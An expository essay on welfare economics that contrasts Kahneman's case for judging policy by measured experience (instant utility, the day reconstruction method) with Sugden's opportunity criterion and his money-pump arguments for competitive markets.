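# Experienced utility or satisfied preferences: Kahneman, Sugden and the standard for judging policies and automated systems

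## Two meanings of utility and the assumption that joined them

Governments often choose between options that help some people and hurt others. A new runway brings cheaper flights and more noise. A sugar tax takes money from people who buy fizzy drinks and may spare some of them an illness. To compare such options, an official needs some account of what makes a person better off. Welfare economics is the branch of economics that studies this problem. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK Treasury's guidance on appraising policies and projects, describes appraisal as estimating the social value of the options, and it takes its idea of social value from welfare economics.

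There are two main accounts of what makes a person better off. One is that their life feels better to them, and the other is that more of what they want happens. Economists call the second standard preference satisfaction, and they usually infer what people want from their choices. The two standards lead to the same judgments as long as people choose what will feel best to them, and much of economics has proceeded as if they do.

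Daniel Kahneman and Robert Sugden both doubted that people choose so consistently, but they drew different conclusions. Kahneman, who died in March 2024, won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, but Starmer and Sugden (2025) recall in *What Daniel Kahneman thought about economics* that he always insisted he was a psychologist, not an economist. Sugden is an economist at the University of East Anglia who has run many experiments on inconsistent choice. In 2005 they published a joint article in the journal *Environmental and Resource Economics* on whether economic appraisal could rest on measured experience. In their separate writings, Kahneman argued for judging policy by measured experience, while Sugden argued for giving people the opportunity to get what they want even when their wants conflict. Sugden is therefore not a plain preference-satisfaction theorist. In emails from 2015, which Sugden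 (2024) published in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, each man called inconsistency "a fact of life".

### From pleasure to a number

"Utility" once meant something close to pleasure. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham began *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) with the claim that pain and pleasure are the "two sovereign masters" of mankind, which both determine what people ought to do and cause what they do. He defined the utility of a thing as its tendency to produce pleasure or happiness, or to prevent pain. He also applied the idea to governments. He held that the interest of a community is the sum of its members' interests, and that a government measure conforms to utility when it increases the community's happiness more than it reduces it.

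Because Bentham gave pleasure both roles, he did not separate choice from feeling. If pleasure drives every choice, then choices show where the pleasure lies. Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, quotes a passage in which Bentham uses money to compare pleasures, counting two as equal when a man is indifferent between the pleasure of a sum of money and some other pleasure. Read sees this faith in individual decisions as a key difference between Bentham and Kahneman.

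The early utilitarians did little measuring. According to McFadden's *The New Science of Pleasure* (2013), they inferred from introspection that utility exists and treated choice as an automatic result of self-interest, so the pursuit of happiness "explained everything, and predicted nothing."

In 1844 Jules Dupuit saw that a demand curve (the amount people buy at each price) also measures what each further unit is worth to them. Take a person who would pay £4 for the first loaf of the week, £3 for the second and £2 for the third. At £2 a loaf, this person buys three, spending £6 on bread that is worth £9 to them. The £3 difference is what Alfred Marshall later named consumer surplus. The calculation works if an extra pound is worth the same to the buyer throughout, and it doesn't require any information about how much they enjoy the bread.

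Some economists still hoped to measure feelings. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth imagined a perfect instrument that would register a person's pleasure from moment to moment. But in 1892 Irving Fisher argued that it was not the economist's job to build a theory of psychology, and that whether pleasure, duty or fear lay behind a desire was two steps removed from the act of choice. Bruni and Sugden (2007), in *The road not taken*, date the break with psychology to the start of the twentieth century, when Vilfredo Pareto reformulated the theory of choice. Until then, they write, neoclassical economics had rested on theoretical and experimental psychology. Eugen Slutsky, John Hicks and Paul Samuelson then perfected a theory in which utility is an ordinal index, a number that only ranks options. If a person picks tea over coffee and coffee over water, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 describe those choices as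 well as 900, 2 and 1 do, because the gaps between the numbers don't measure how much nicer the tea is.

The word "utility" had come to have two meanings, and in *Back to Bentham?* Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) gave them separate names. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad an outcome feels to the person living through it. *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, which an observer infers from those choices.

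### The case for ignoring experience, and two toasters

Kahneman and colleagues identify two standard arguments for leaving experienced utility out of economics. One is that feelings are private, so nobody can observe or measure them. The other is that nobody needs to measure them, because rational people who want to feel as good as possible will choose whatever achieves that, so their choices already provide all the information needed.

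The argument from choice matters more because it determines whether an analyst who cannot measure pleasure can infer it from people's purchases. But the argument covers only rational people who *wish* to maximise how they feel. A person can miss the most pleasant option by mistake, or pass it over because they want something else.

On measurement, Kahneman and colleagues reply that psychologists routinely measure private events. The loudness of a noise and the felt temperature of a limb are as subjective as pain, yet the intensity people report rises with the physical stimulus in an orderly way that looks similar across people. Reports of the pleasure of drinking sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks follow the same pattern, and researchers can supplement them with facial expressions and other bodily signs. Kahneman and colleagues admit that the different measures agree only imperfectly.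 This is a decent case for measuring responses to sugar and shocks, but it gives weaker support for measuring how a person feels about a career.

Their reply to the argument from choice begins with a thought experiment that the economist Paul Romer suggested. A man with profound amnesia has two toasters. The one on the right works normally, but the one on the left gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast, and his gasp and the speed with which he pulls back his hand show that it hurts. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. Their decision utility is therefore equal for him, even though his experienced utility from using them is very different.

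If this man uses each toaster half the time, repairing the left one would spare him about 180 shocks a year. But before breakfast he would pay nothing for the repair, so an economist who looked only at his choices would conclude that it has no value. A defender of choice could correctly answer that the man lacks a fact, and would use the right-hand toaster if someone told him about the left. But that answer gives up the disputed claim that people's actual choices contain everything an economist needs to know.

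The amnesia in this example is rare, and an invented case can show only that the two utilities can differ. Kahneman and colleagues base their wider claim on experiments with people whose memories work normally. They also hedge more than their title suggests. They do not endorse Bentham's view of pleasure and pain as sovereign masters, and they confine their analysis to situations in which "a separate value judgment" makes experienced utility a relevant test of outcomes. Read finds this passage unsettling in a paper called *Back to Bentham?*, because Bentham's theory rested on that judgement, whereas Kahneman and colleagues treat it as optional. Without it, the toaster example shows that choices can fail to reflect how an outcome feels, but not that feelings are what a government should count.

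### Cost-benefit analysis and coherent preferences

Cost-benefit analysis appraises a policy by adding up its gains and losses in money. The UK's transport guidance, *TAG Unit A1.1 Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2025), notes that the Treasury recommends it for appraising options. The analyst can value a gain at a person's willingness to pay, the most they would give to get it, and a loss at their willingness to accept, the least they would take to give up what they have. Suppose a footpath would cost £100,000 to build, its users would together pay £150,000 for it, and neighbours who would lose some privacy would want £30,000 in compensation. The path passes because its gains exceed its costs and losses by £20,000. For things that aren't sold directly, such as quiet or a view, analysts often get these figures from surveys.

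A sum like this makes sense only if each person has one value for each thing. Economists have met this condition by assuming coherent preferences, and Sugden (2005), in *Coping with Preference Anomalies in Cost–Benefit Analysis*, sets out what this requires. Preferences must be stable, so they do not change sharply over short periods. They must be independent of context, so the same options bring out the same preferences however the choice is framed. They must also be internally consistent, which covers several formal rules. Completeness means that a person can rank any two options. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The independence axiom, which concerns risk, means that someone who prefers A to B still prefers A when both come with the same added chance of some third outcome.

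Sugden observes that economists explain cost-benefit analysis in different ways. Some present it as a way to maximise social welfare, others as a stand-in for an ideal political process that takes account of how strongly people prefer things, and others as a simulation of an ideal competitive market. If each person has a single ranking of outcomes that governs both their shopping and their voting, these explanations can all be true together. Without that single ranking, they diverge, and the analyst has to decide what the money totals measure.

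A preference anomaly is a systematic pattern of choice that coherent preferences cannot produce. People's choices also vary at random. When experimenters give people the same choice between two lotteries twice in one session, perhaps only minutes apart, about a quarter typically choose differently the second time. Random errors like these may average out in a large survey, but an anomaly biases the answers in a predictable direction, so a bigger sample does not remove it. Sugden identifies two anomalies that have caused particular trouble for cost-benefit surveys: people's willingness to accept differs from their willingness to pay for the same good, and the values they state seem to respond too little to how much of the good is on offer.

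### Ten pounds at 10:30, five pounds at 10:35

Sugden illustrates the gap between selling and buying prices with a woman who owns some good. At 10:30 she gets the chance to sell it and will accept no less than £10. The price is £10, so she sells. At 10:35 she gets the chance to buy it back, but now she will pay at most £5.

Neither answer is odd on its own, since a seller prefers a higher price and a buyer a lower one, but together they are inconsistent. Her £10 minimum means that being without the good and £10 richer is exactly as good to her as where she started. Her £5 maximum means that this position is also exactly as good as having the good back and being £5 richer. Having the good and an extra £5 is therefore no better to her than having the good and no extra money, yet she prefers more money to less. If her preferences were coherent, she would pay up to £10 to get the good back. Poverty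 cannot explain her refusal, because she already has the £10.

Any of the conditions could have failed. Perhaps her preferences were unstable and she came to value the good less within five minutes, so the £10 figure was out of date by 10:35. Her preferences may instead depend on context, so that she values the good at £10 whenever she is selling and at £5 whenever she is buying. Or perhaps both comparisons held throughout, but she breaks a consistency rule such as transitivity, so the comparisons can't be combined. We cannot tell from her two prices which explanation is right. Sugden thinks most of the anomalies that cause problems for cost-benefit analysis come from dependence on context.

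This does practical damage, because an analyst's choice of question can reverse a decision. Imagine a thousand people like her and a small park that would cost £7,000 to save from development. If the analyst asks what they would accept to give up the park, their answers total £10,000 and the park is saved. If the analyst asks the same people what they would pay to keep it, their answers total £5,000 and the park is developed.

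Sugden disagrees with economists who regard anomalies as laboratory errors that people learn to avoid in decisions that matter to them, though he designed his 2005 proposal so that it would not depend on who is right. He reports that in experiments he ran with Robin Cubitt, Graham Loomes and Chris Starmer, violations of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, often persisted after participants had faced the same tasks repeatedly for real rewards. Some anomalies may still fade with practice.

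### Conflict among preferences and conflict with well-being

The woman's preferences conflict with each other, whereas the amnesiac's conflict with his well-being. He is indifferent between the toasters every morning, and no rule of consistency forbids that. Kahneman (1997), in *New Challenges to the Rationality Assumption*, makes this distinction more generally. Logical criteria of rationality concern only how a person's preferences fit together, while substantive criteria require an independent evaluation of how the person's decisions turn out, such as how the outcomes feel. In an interview with Catherine Herfeld, who studies the methods of economics, Kahneman said that the concept of rationality underlying rational choice theory was coherence, and he called this "a big problem".

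Fixing one failure need not fix the other. An adviser might persuade the woman to settle on a single price without learning whether the good makes her life more pleasant. Teaching the amnesiac to be consistent would not help him. In the book version of the same paper, Kahneman points out that the assumption of rationality supports the position that social policy need not protect people from the consequences of their choices. Both cases weaken that position, because the woman's choices leave it unclear which consequence she prefers and the amnesiac's choices hurt him even though they are consistent.

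## Kahneman's case for judging policy by measured experience

Nobody could learn from the amnesiac's choices that the left-hand toaster hurts him, so an evaluator who cares about the pain has to measure it directly. Measuring the pain of one electric shock is fairly easy, but a policy changes thousands of moments in a person's life, improving some and worsening others, and the evaluator has to combine the measurements. In 1997 Kahneman and colleagues set out a formal theory of how to do this.

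### From moments to a total

The theory starts from *instant utility*, which is how good or bad a person feels at one moment. The scale needs a zero, which Kahneman and colleagues explain by comparison with temperature. Hot and cold are two scales that meet where something feels neither hot nor cold, and pleasure and distress meet in the same way. In a standard demonstration, a person puts one hand in warm water and the other in warmer water, and after a while both hands feel neither hot nor cold. The neutral feeling is the same in both hands even though the water temperatures differ, so it can serve as a fixed point for comparing one occasion with another.

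Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, examines the theory's assumptions one at a time and doubts that this zero stays fixed. Someone who becomes rich enough to eat caviar might start to rate tuna lower. If tuna now gives them less pleasure, the rating should fall. The worry is that they might feel exactly as before but report a lower number because their idea of "neutral" has moved up. A laboratory session is too short for this to happen, but a policy can last for decades.

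A *utility profile* plots instant utility, the level of feeling at each moment, against time throughout an episode. In the theory, an evaluator can join profiles end to end, so one outcome might consist of a safari in Kenya plus the later evenings of showing slides and telling stories about it, without the weeks in between.

*Total utility* is the area between the curve and the neutral line, with any area below the line counted as negative. If u(t) is instant utility at time t, then total utility is U = ∫ u(t) dt. When the feeling stays level for stretches of time, the integral is the sum of each level multiplied by the hours spent at it. Edgeworth had the same area in mind when he imagined his pleasure-recording instrument.

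Kahneman and colleagues offer two ways to understand this total. It can be a standard for checking people's own judgments of past episodes, much as grammar is a standard for checking speech. Economists may prefer to see it as the quantity a benevolent planner would try to maximise, which is the reading that matters for policy.

### What the integral requires

Someone could combine a day's moments in other ways, such as judging the day by its best hour or giving the evening double weight. Kahneman and colleagues prove that the integral follows from a short set of conditions, so anyone who rejects the integral must reject at least one condition.

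Two of the conditions are hard to dispute. The first is that adding a neutral period to an experience must not change how good or bad it is overall, so ten minutes of pain followed by an hour of feeling neither good nor bad is exactly as bad as ten minutes of pain alone. The second is that improving any moment must never make the whole experience worse.

*Separability*, a more demanding condition, requires that if one stretch of feeling is better than another, it stays better whatever comes before or after it. This is plainly false of activities. A strenuous walk may be a better way to spend the afternoon than reading a book if you spent the morning at a computer, but a worse one if you spent it playing tennis. Kahneman and colleagues therefore apply the condition to feelings instead of activities. The ratings have to include every effect of what came earlier and of what the person expects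 to come next, so if tennis has tired the walker's legs, the walk gets a low score.

*Time neutrality* means that a minute of a given feeling counts the same whenever it happens, so only the time a person spends at each level of feeling matters, not the order. Economists usually allow people to discount the future, giving later outcomes less weight. Suppose a night out brings one hour at +6 and then ten hours of hangover at −1 the next day. The total is −4, but someone who gives tomorrow half weight gets +1 and goes out. Kahneman and colleagues grant that people give more weight to immediate outcomes when they make decisions. But total utility isn't evaluated from any particular date, so they think the planner should weight tonight and tomorrow equally.

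The integral also depends on what the ratings mean. If a one-point step stands for the same amount of feeling anywhere on the scale, the evaluator can add the ratings as they are. But the ratings may only rank moments, so that 6 feels better than 5 by some unknown amount. The evaluator must then convert them before adding, and the formula becomes U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt, where v never falls as the rating rises and equals zero at the neutral point. The evaluator can use judgements about duration to determine v. In an example from Mitrouchev, a planner who thinks one minute of pain at −5 is as bad as two minutes at −3 should make −5 count twice as much as −3.

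The scale must also mean the same thing from one episode to the next, which Kahneman and colleagues admit is unlikely for episodes as far apart as infancy and adulthood. Adding up ratings across a population raises the further problem of comparing one person's ratings with another's.

### Half an hour off the commute

Imagine a commuter whose day consists of the three activities below, and a new road that turns half an hour of commuting into leisure.

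| Activity | Rating | Hours before | Utility before | Hours after | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuting | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Work | +1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leisure | +3 | 3 | 9 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Whole day | | 12 | 16 | 12 | 18 |

The road adds 2 to the total, because half an hour of the day moves up by four points.

The commuter's answer to a willingness-to-pay survey would depend on how much better they expect to feel, how much money they have and anything else they want from the road. Two commuters whose days would both improve by 2 might offer £10 and £2 just because one is richer. The evaluator can learn from the profile how much the day improves and in which hours. They can also see that the improvement depends on what people do with the time saved. If the commuter's employer takes the spare half hour for work, the total rises only to 17.

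However, the figure of 2 has no monetary value attached. To decide whether to build the road, the evaluator needs to know how the same money would affect people's days if the government spent it on something else or left it with taxpayers.

Some mistakes in measurement would matter more than others. If the true neutral point were one point lower than the evaluator thought, every rating would rise by one and the totals would be 28 and 30, so the road would still add 2. The neutral point matters when a policy changes how many hours people have. A treatment that gave someone an extra hour rated −0.5 would lower their total, but with the corrected neutral point the hour would be rated +0.5 and would raise the total. If the ratings only rank moments, the size of the road's benefit is uncertain. If +3 feels only twice as good as +1, the gain shrinks from 2 to 1.5, and another scheme might have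 a larger gain.

### The separate value judgement

The arithmetic shows that the commuter's day feels better with the road. Whether the government should build roads for that reason depends on a separate value judgement, which Kahneman and colleagues leave to others. Somebody has to decide, for example, that this road's purpose is to make people's days more pleasant, and not mainly to get ambulances to a village. They say the set of cases that qualify is "certainly not empty", though it does not include all human outcomes.

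They also say they are not supporting paternalism, only rejecting one of the usual arguments against it, that people generally know what is good for them. They think a sounder case for leaving people alone rests on the value of freedom and the danger that officials will abuse their power. So an official could accept total utility as a measure of how well people's lives are going and still refuse to force anyone to increase it.

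### Reconstructing yesterday

The theory requires a record of how people feel over time. Experience sampling comes closest to providing one. Researchers prompt participants several times a day to record where they are, what they are doing and how they feel. But the method is expensive and burdensome, and it often misses brief or uncommon events.

In *The Day Reconstruction Method (DRM)*, Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2004) describe a less demanding alternative. Participants first write a diary of the previous day, treating it as a series of scenes in a film. They give each episode a short name, such as "commuting to work", and note roughly when it began and ended. Most episodes last between 15 minutes and two hours. A new one might begin when the person changes location, activity or companions. The diary is private, and participants can keep it.

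They then open a second envelope and use the diary to answer questions about each episode. They record when it happened, what they were doing, where they were and who they were with. They also rate 12 feelings from 0 to 6, including happiness, worry, tiredness, competence and impatience for the episode to end. The questions come in a separate envelope because people who already knew them might choose or remember their episodes differently. The whole procedure takes 45 to 75 minutes.

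In *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience* (2004), Kahneman, Alan Krueger, David Schkade, Norbert Schwarz and Arthur Stone surveyed a convenience sample of 1,018 employed women in Texas. They analysed the answers of the 909 who had worked on the day covered by the survey. The women reported an average of 14.1 episodes each, and an episode lasted about an hour on average.

The table gives the results for six of the 16 activities. Positive feeling is the average rating for happiness, warmth and enjoyment. Negative feeling is the average rating for six unpleasant feelings, such as frustration and worry. Net feeling is positive feeling minus negative feeling.

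| Activity | Hours a day | Positive feeling | Negative feeling | Net feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialising | 2.3 | 4.59 | 0.57 | 4.02 |
| Relaxing | 2.2 | 4.42 | 0.51 | 3.91 |
| Watching television | 2.2 | 4.19 | 0.58 | 3.61 |
| Taking care of children | 1.1 | 3.86 | 0.91 | 2.95 |
| Working | 6.9 | 3.62 | 0.97 | 2.65 |
| Commuting | 1.6 | 3.45 | 0.89 | 2.56 |

The low score for childcare is surprising because time with their children came top in earlier surveys that asked people how much they enjoyed various activities in general. Kahneman suggests that people answer the general question from their beliefs ("I enjoy my kids") and a question about a specific occasion from what happened ("but they were a pain last night"). The women felt better in their children's company than with clients, co-workers or their boss, so the low score may have more to do with the chores.

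With these figures, moving half an hour from commuting to relaxing would add about 0.7 to a woman's day. Even commuting has a positive net score, but the questionnaire does not use the neutral point of the 1997 theory. A rating of 0 means the feeling was absent, and someone who rates pleasant and unpleasant feelings equally may or may not feel neutral. An evaluator can still use the scores to compare two ways of spending the same hours, but should be wary of using them to judge whether a whole day was good or bad.

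Immediate circumstances made a large difference to how the women felt. Women under constant pressure to work quickly rated their enjoyment of work at 2.88, against 3.96 for women under no such pressure. Income mattered much less. Its correlation with net feeling was only 0.05, compared with 0.20 for life satisfaction, a person's overall rating of their life. Kahneman's explanation is that rich people think of their wealth when asked about their life as a whole, but on an ordinary day they mostly think about other things. So a policy that raises incomes could look better in a survey of life satisfaction than in one of reconstructed days.

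To check whether people remember the previous day accurately enough, Kahneman and the other researchers compared their results with an earlier experience-sampling study of 179 men and women, most of them in stressful jobs in New York. Both groups showed nearly the same pattern over the day. Tiredness fell during the morning and rose again later, whereas someone guessing would probably expect it to rise steadily. This is good evidence that the women were recalling their day and not just reporting their general beliefs. The match is between the averages of two different groups, so it cannot show that any one woman's ratings were accurate, but averages may be enough for judging a policy.

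### An alternative to asking what people would pay

In *Experienced Utility as a Standard of Policy Evaluation*, Kahneman and Sugden (2005) consider the day reconstruction method as a possible alternative to contingent valuation, the use of surveys to find out what people would pay.

To say what quieter nights would be worth, a person has to predict how the quiet would feel. Kahneman and Sugden hold that such predictions contain systematic errors, because people underestimate how much they will get used to a change and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about, such as noise when they answer a survey about it. These errors produce preference anomalies, which an evaluator might avoid by measuring experience directly.

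In *Objective Happiness*, Kahneman (1999) had already called it risky to infer people's feelings from their preferences, and suggested that losses may outweigh gains more in decisions than in experience. If that is right, the woman who would sell her good for £10 but pay only £5 for it might miss it much less than her selling price implies.

Someone who reconstructs yesterday does not have to make a forecast or name a price. An official studying aircraft noise could ask people who live under a flight path, and similar people who don't, to reconstruct an ordinary day, without mentioning aircraft to either group. But the people who hate noise most may have moved away, which would make the flight path look less harmful than it is. The method is also harder to apply to a runway that does not exist yet, because nobody can reconstruct a day beside it. The official has to assume that its neighbours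 will feel much like the neighbours of existing runways, whereas in a willingness-to-pay survey the official could ask people about the plan itself.

Kahneman and Sugden also raise an objection to the standard they are exploring, in a passage that Mitrouchev quotes. A person might see life as a stock of good and bad memories, and memory is "more like a photograph album than a home movie". The life with the highest total utility may then not be the one that leaves the best memories. One answer is that people feel something whenever they recall a memory, and the total includes those moments too. Mitrouchev allows this, but notes that including them makes the standard hard to put into practice. This answer also won't satisfy someone who values their memories whether or not they ever recall them, a view Kahneman later came closer to.

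### Football, beer and future Tuesdays

Mitrouchev considers separability, the assumption that the order of experiences makes no difference to their total utility, perhaps the most problematic of the theory's assumptions. In one example, John plays football and then has a beer. He rates the match at 6, partly because he is looking forward to the beer, and the beer at 7, because he has earned it. If he has the beer first, he rates it at 5 and then rates the match at −3 because he is running on a full stomach. The total is 13 in the first order and 2 in the second.

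Mitrouchev reports that Kahneman replies in later work that separability concerns feelings, whereas John swapped two events. The swap made John feel worse, and the two totals correctly reflect this. Separability would be violated only if a feeling rated 6 followed by one rated 7 differed in value from the same feelings in reverse order.

Kahneman used a thought experiment to examine whether the order of pleasures matters in itself. A man wins $500 and then $10,000, and promptly dies or loses his memory. The order of the prizes matters because he would hardly have noticed the $500 after winning $10,000. But if we know only that he had two pleasures before he died, one much greater than the other, Kahneman sees no compelling reason to care which came first. Mitrouchev finds it unclear what the man's death adds. Presumably it removes the after-effects, since a man who lived on might get more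 from remembering a day that ended with the greater pleasure.

Mitrouchev would restrict separability to episodes far enough apart that neither affects how the other feels. The theory doesn't need this restriction if the ratings already include such effects, but people applying it may well need it. For example, an analyst might assign the Texas women's average score for relaxing to the half hour that a new road frees up. This would treat activities as separable, which Kahneman and his co-authors rejected in 1997. The extra half hour might be less enjoyable after three hours of leisure, or it might leave the commuter fresher for work the next day. It would be safer to measure whole days with and without the road.

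Mitrouchev challenges time neutrality by imagining someone who rates getting up for work at −2 and playing with the cat in the evening at 7, and who thinks the time with the cat deserves extra weight. Mitrouchev also sets out the best-known defence of neutrality, from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit described a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over much milder pain on a Wednesday. Parfit accepted that someone could have a reason to choose the worse pain, such as penance or a wish to become tougher, but he held that the mere fact that it will be Tuesday is not a reason.

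The same test works for the cat owner. If the evenings feel better than the mornings, the ratings of 7 and −2 already reflect that. If this person values time with the cat for more than how it feels, the disagreement is about whether feelings are the right criterion, which is part of the separate value judgement. Mitrouchev asks whether people always need a reason for such a preference, and points out that equal weighting is as much an ethical judgement as unequal weighting. Both points are fair, and they count against telling people how to weigh the hours of their own lives. But an official who gave up equal weights would have to decide whose mornings matter less, with no obvious grounds for deciding.

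### What a measurement leaves out

Read tries to work out what the separate value judgement would involve. Read proposes that for an official to judge one episode better than another because its total utility was higher, the measurement must be comprehensive and the episode must be personally independent.

*Comprehensiveness* means that the measurement captures everything a person feels at each moment. Someone at a party who is asked how happy they are may report their enjoyment of the party and leave out their worry about a medical test. Kahneman's studies of colonoscopy, an internal examination of the bowel, relied on patients' ratings of their pain. Read wonders whether the patients also felt fear, hope or even curiosity, and whether the pain scale captured all of these feelings.

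Asking about more feelings answers part of Read's objection. The day reconstruction questionnaire covers 12, including worry, and participants do not have to say what caused each one. But the official still has to decide which feelings count when combining the ratings into a single number. In the Texas study, work ranked second from bottom for positive feeling but near the top for feeling competent, scoring 4.45 against 3.95 for watching television. The researchers left competence out of their measure of positive feeling. Including it as a fourth item would have cut television's lead over work from 0.57 to about 0.30.

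*Personal independence* means that an episode would add the same amount of utility to any life, without changing the rest of it. Read could not think of a single episode that meets this condition. A party gives pleasure from the moment the invitation arrives, and its effects never entirely disappear. Read had a painful colonoscopy as a PhD student and still doubles up in fear at the thought of it, so a record of his pain on the day would leave out some of the harm.

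An evaluator can extend the episode to include anticipation and memories, as with the slide shows after the safari. In reply, Read argues that some effects may always fall outside the episode unless it covers a whole life, and provisionally concludes that the set of usable cases "may actually be empty or at least very small".

That conclusion is hard to avoid for a single event in one person's life. A policy can be easier to judge, because an official needs only the difference between people who live with it and similar people who don't. Commuters who have used a road for five years are influenced by their memories and expectations of it on every day they report, so a large enough sample of their days will include many of the effects that worry Read. The effects it misses would change the result only if they were large and mostly in one direction. It is reasonable to assume they aren't for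 commuting, noise or pressure at work, which people experience day after day. That assumption is much riskier for surgery or schooling, where a bad month can affect how someone feels for decades, and an official who stops measuring too soon may pick the wrong option.

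## Sugden's case for opportunity without consistent preferences

Sugden accepts that people's choices are inconsistent, but rather than have officials measure feelings, he wants to keep *consumer sovereignty*, the principle that an economy should supply what consumers want and will pay for. Economists have usually defended this principle by assuming that consumers have coherent preferences and are better off when they satisfy them. Sugden explains in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, a reply to the economist Christian Schubert, that he aims to defend the principle without that assumption.

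Sugden thinks the word "sovereignty" suits his version better. A sovereign expresses her will and her subjects obey. She does not report a preference to an observer who then decides how much weight to give it. In a competitive market, producers profit by supplying whatever people will pay for, whether people have good reasons, bad reasons or none. Sugden values this responsiveness, which doesn't depend on whether people's wants today agree with yesterday's.

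Sugden's opportunity standard differs from preference satisfaction when a person's wants conflict. An economist who judges a policy by preference satisfaction has to decide which wants to count. One popular solution is to work out what the person would want if they made no mistakes. Sugden rejects this, partly because he thinks context-independent preferences often do not exist, as Collins notes in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*. Sugden instead judges arrangements by what people are free to obtain, whatever they turn out to want.

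### What the criterion requires

Sugden (2004), in *The opportunity criterion*, turned this idea into a formal test. He and Ben McQuillin revised the wording slightly in 2012, and Sugden (2016), in *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity*, builds on the revised version. The revised version describes a simple economy in which people own goods and money and can only exchange them. Each person has an *opportunity set*, the trades from which they can pick one. A combination of trades is *feasible* if the amounts some people receive equal the amounts others give up. One trade *dominates* another if it leaves the person with more money and the same amount of everything else.

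An arrangement satisfies the opportunity criterion if it meets two conditions:

1. The trades that people actually choose from their opportunity sets are feasible together.
2. For every feasible combination of trades that the arrangement does not allow, at least one person is already free to make a trade that dominates their part in it.

Let Oᵢ be person i's opportunity set, and let q = (q₁, …, qₙ) be any feasible combination of trades in which at least one person's trade is not in their set. Condition 2 requires that, for some person i, Oᵢ contains a trade that dominates qᵢ.

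If Ann owns a bicycle, Ben has £100 and the law bans second-hand sales, the ban prevents a feasible sale at £60. Since neither of them has a better offer, the ban fails the criterion. We can conclude this without knowing whether Ann would sell or Ben would buy, because it is enough that both might want to. The test requires only one assumption about their tastes, which is that they like having more money.

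Economists more often ask whether an outcome is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no feasible change would benefit somebody without harming anybody else. If Ann wants at least £90 for the bicycle and Ben would pay at most £50, the ban makes neither of them worse off, and the outcome may well be Pareto-optimal. It still fails Sugden's test, which covers what they might want as well as what they do want.

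The Strong Opportunity Criterion, which Sugden added in 2016, applies the same test to every group of people, including a group of one, trading only what its members own. Everyone must therefore be free to keep what they started with. Suppose a government takes £100 from one person, gives it to another and then lets everybody trade at market prices. This can satisfy the original criterion, because the person who received the money has no reason to agree to give it back. It fails the strong criterion, because the person who paid was not free to keep the £100. The policy would pass only if the government treated people's holdings after the transfer as the starting point.

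### Why competition protects an inconsistent customer

A traditional argument for coherent preferences is that people who lack them are easy to exploit. Suppose a woman will pay up to £30 for a concert ticket in the morning but will sell it for as little as £10 in the afternoon, when she is tired. A dealer who knows this and has no competitors can sell her the ticket for £30 and buy it back for £10. She ends the day with no ticket and £20 less than she started with. Economists call this a *money pump*, because the dealer could do it again the next day.

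Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, showed that people can violate all the standard consistency assumptions without being vulnerable to money pumps. The woman with the ticket is vulnerable, but Sugden found in his 2004 model that competition protects people like her. The £20 profit attracts other dealers, who can win her business only by charging her less or paying her more.

| Situation | She buys at | She sells at | Her loss |
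|---|---|---|---|
| One dealer | £30 | £10 | £20 |
| A rival makes a better offer | £26 | £14 | £12 |
| More rivals arrive | £21 | £19 | £2 |
| No dealer can profit by entering | £20 | £20 | £0 |

If dealing costs nothing, the rivals keep outbidding one another until the gap disappears. The woman is as inconsistent as before, but her inconsistency no longer costs her anything. She even gets a price £10 better than her limit in each trade.

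The price at which trade settles, £20 or otherwise, depends on everyone else who wants to buy or sell. In the model, traders make public offers and consumers act on their desires of the moment. Sugden assumes only that traders can predict what consumers will do in total, and that consumers always prefer a better price. When no trader could profit by entering, every traded good has a single price at which anyone can buy or sell as much as they choose, and consumers' purchases of it equal their sales.

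A short argument shows that such a market satisfies the criterion. In any feasible combination of trades, the amounts balance, so the values of each person's part at market prices add up to zero. If every part has a value of zero, everyone is trading at market prices, which they are already free to do. Otherwise somebody's part has a negative value, and that person is giving up more than the market would require. For example, if Carl would pay Dana £23 for a ticket that costs £20 elsewhere, his part in the deal is dominated, because he could have the same ticket and keep £3. The argument does not assume that Carl's preferences are consistent. It also applies to any group of people, so the market satisfies the strong criterion too.

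Sugden also proves a rough converse. In a tiny economy, an arrangement with two prices can pass the strong test. Suppose Finn can buy tickets from Eve only at £30 and sell to her only at £10. If we add an exact copy of each person, the arrangement fails the test, because the two Finns could trade with each other at £20 but the arrangement does not allow it. As the number of copies grows without limit, the only arrangements that keep passing are almost the same as a market with one price.

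These results depend heavily on customers responding to prices. A dealer who can hide a fee until the woman has committed herself may keep part of the £20, because rivals cannot attract her with a saving she doesn't notice. The theorems also don't show whether she would have enjoyed the concert. An evaluator who followed Kahneman would want to know how she felt that day, but Sugden does not think the omission undermines the value of her freedom. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, quotes Sugden's view that even someone whose choices lead to a clear loss can say she "has done what she wanted to do, when she wanted to do it".

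### Simulating a market that doesn't exist

Governments mostly use cost-benefit analysis for things that markets do not supply well, such as roads and clean air. In his 2005 paper, Sugden proposed that analysts estimate what people would gain if an ideal competitive market supplied these goods. He regards this as a set of accounting conventions, similar to those for national income. People with different values can use the figures as common information about a project and still reject the project for other reasons.

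The quantity to estimate is *surplus*. A person is *price-sensitive* if, whenever they would make a transaction with an extra outlay of x pounds, they would also make it with any smaller extra outlay. Their surplus, x\*, is the highest extra outlay at which they would still go ahead. If someone pays £4 to park at a beach and would still go if the trip cost up to £7 more, their surplus is £7. Surplus from a loss is negative, so someone who would need £10 to give up a parking space has a surplus of −£10 from giving it up for nothing.

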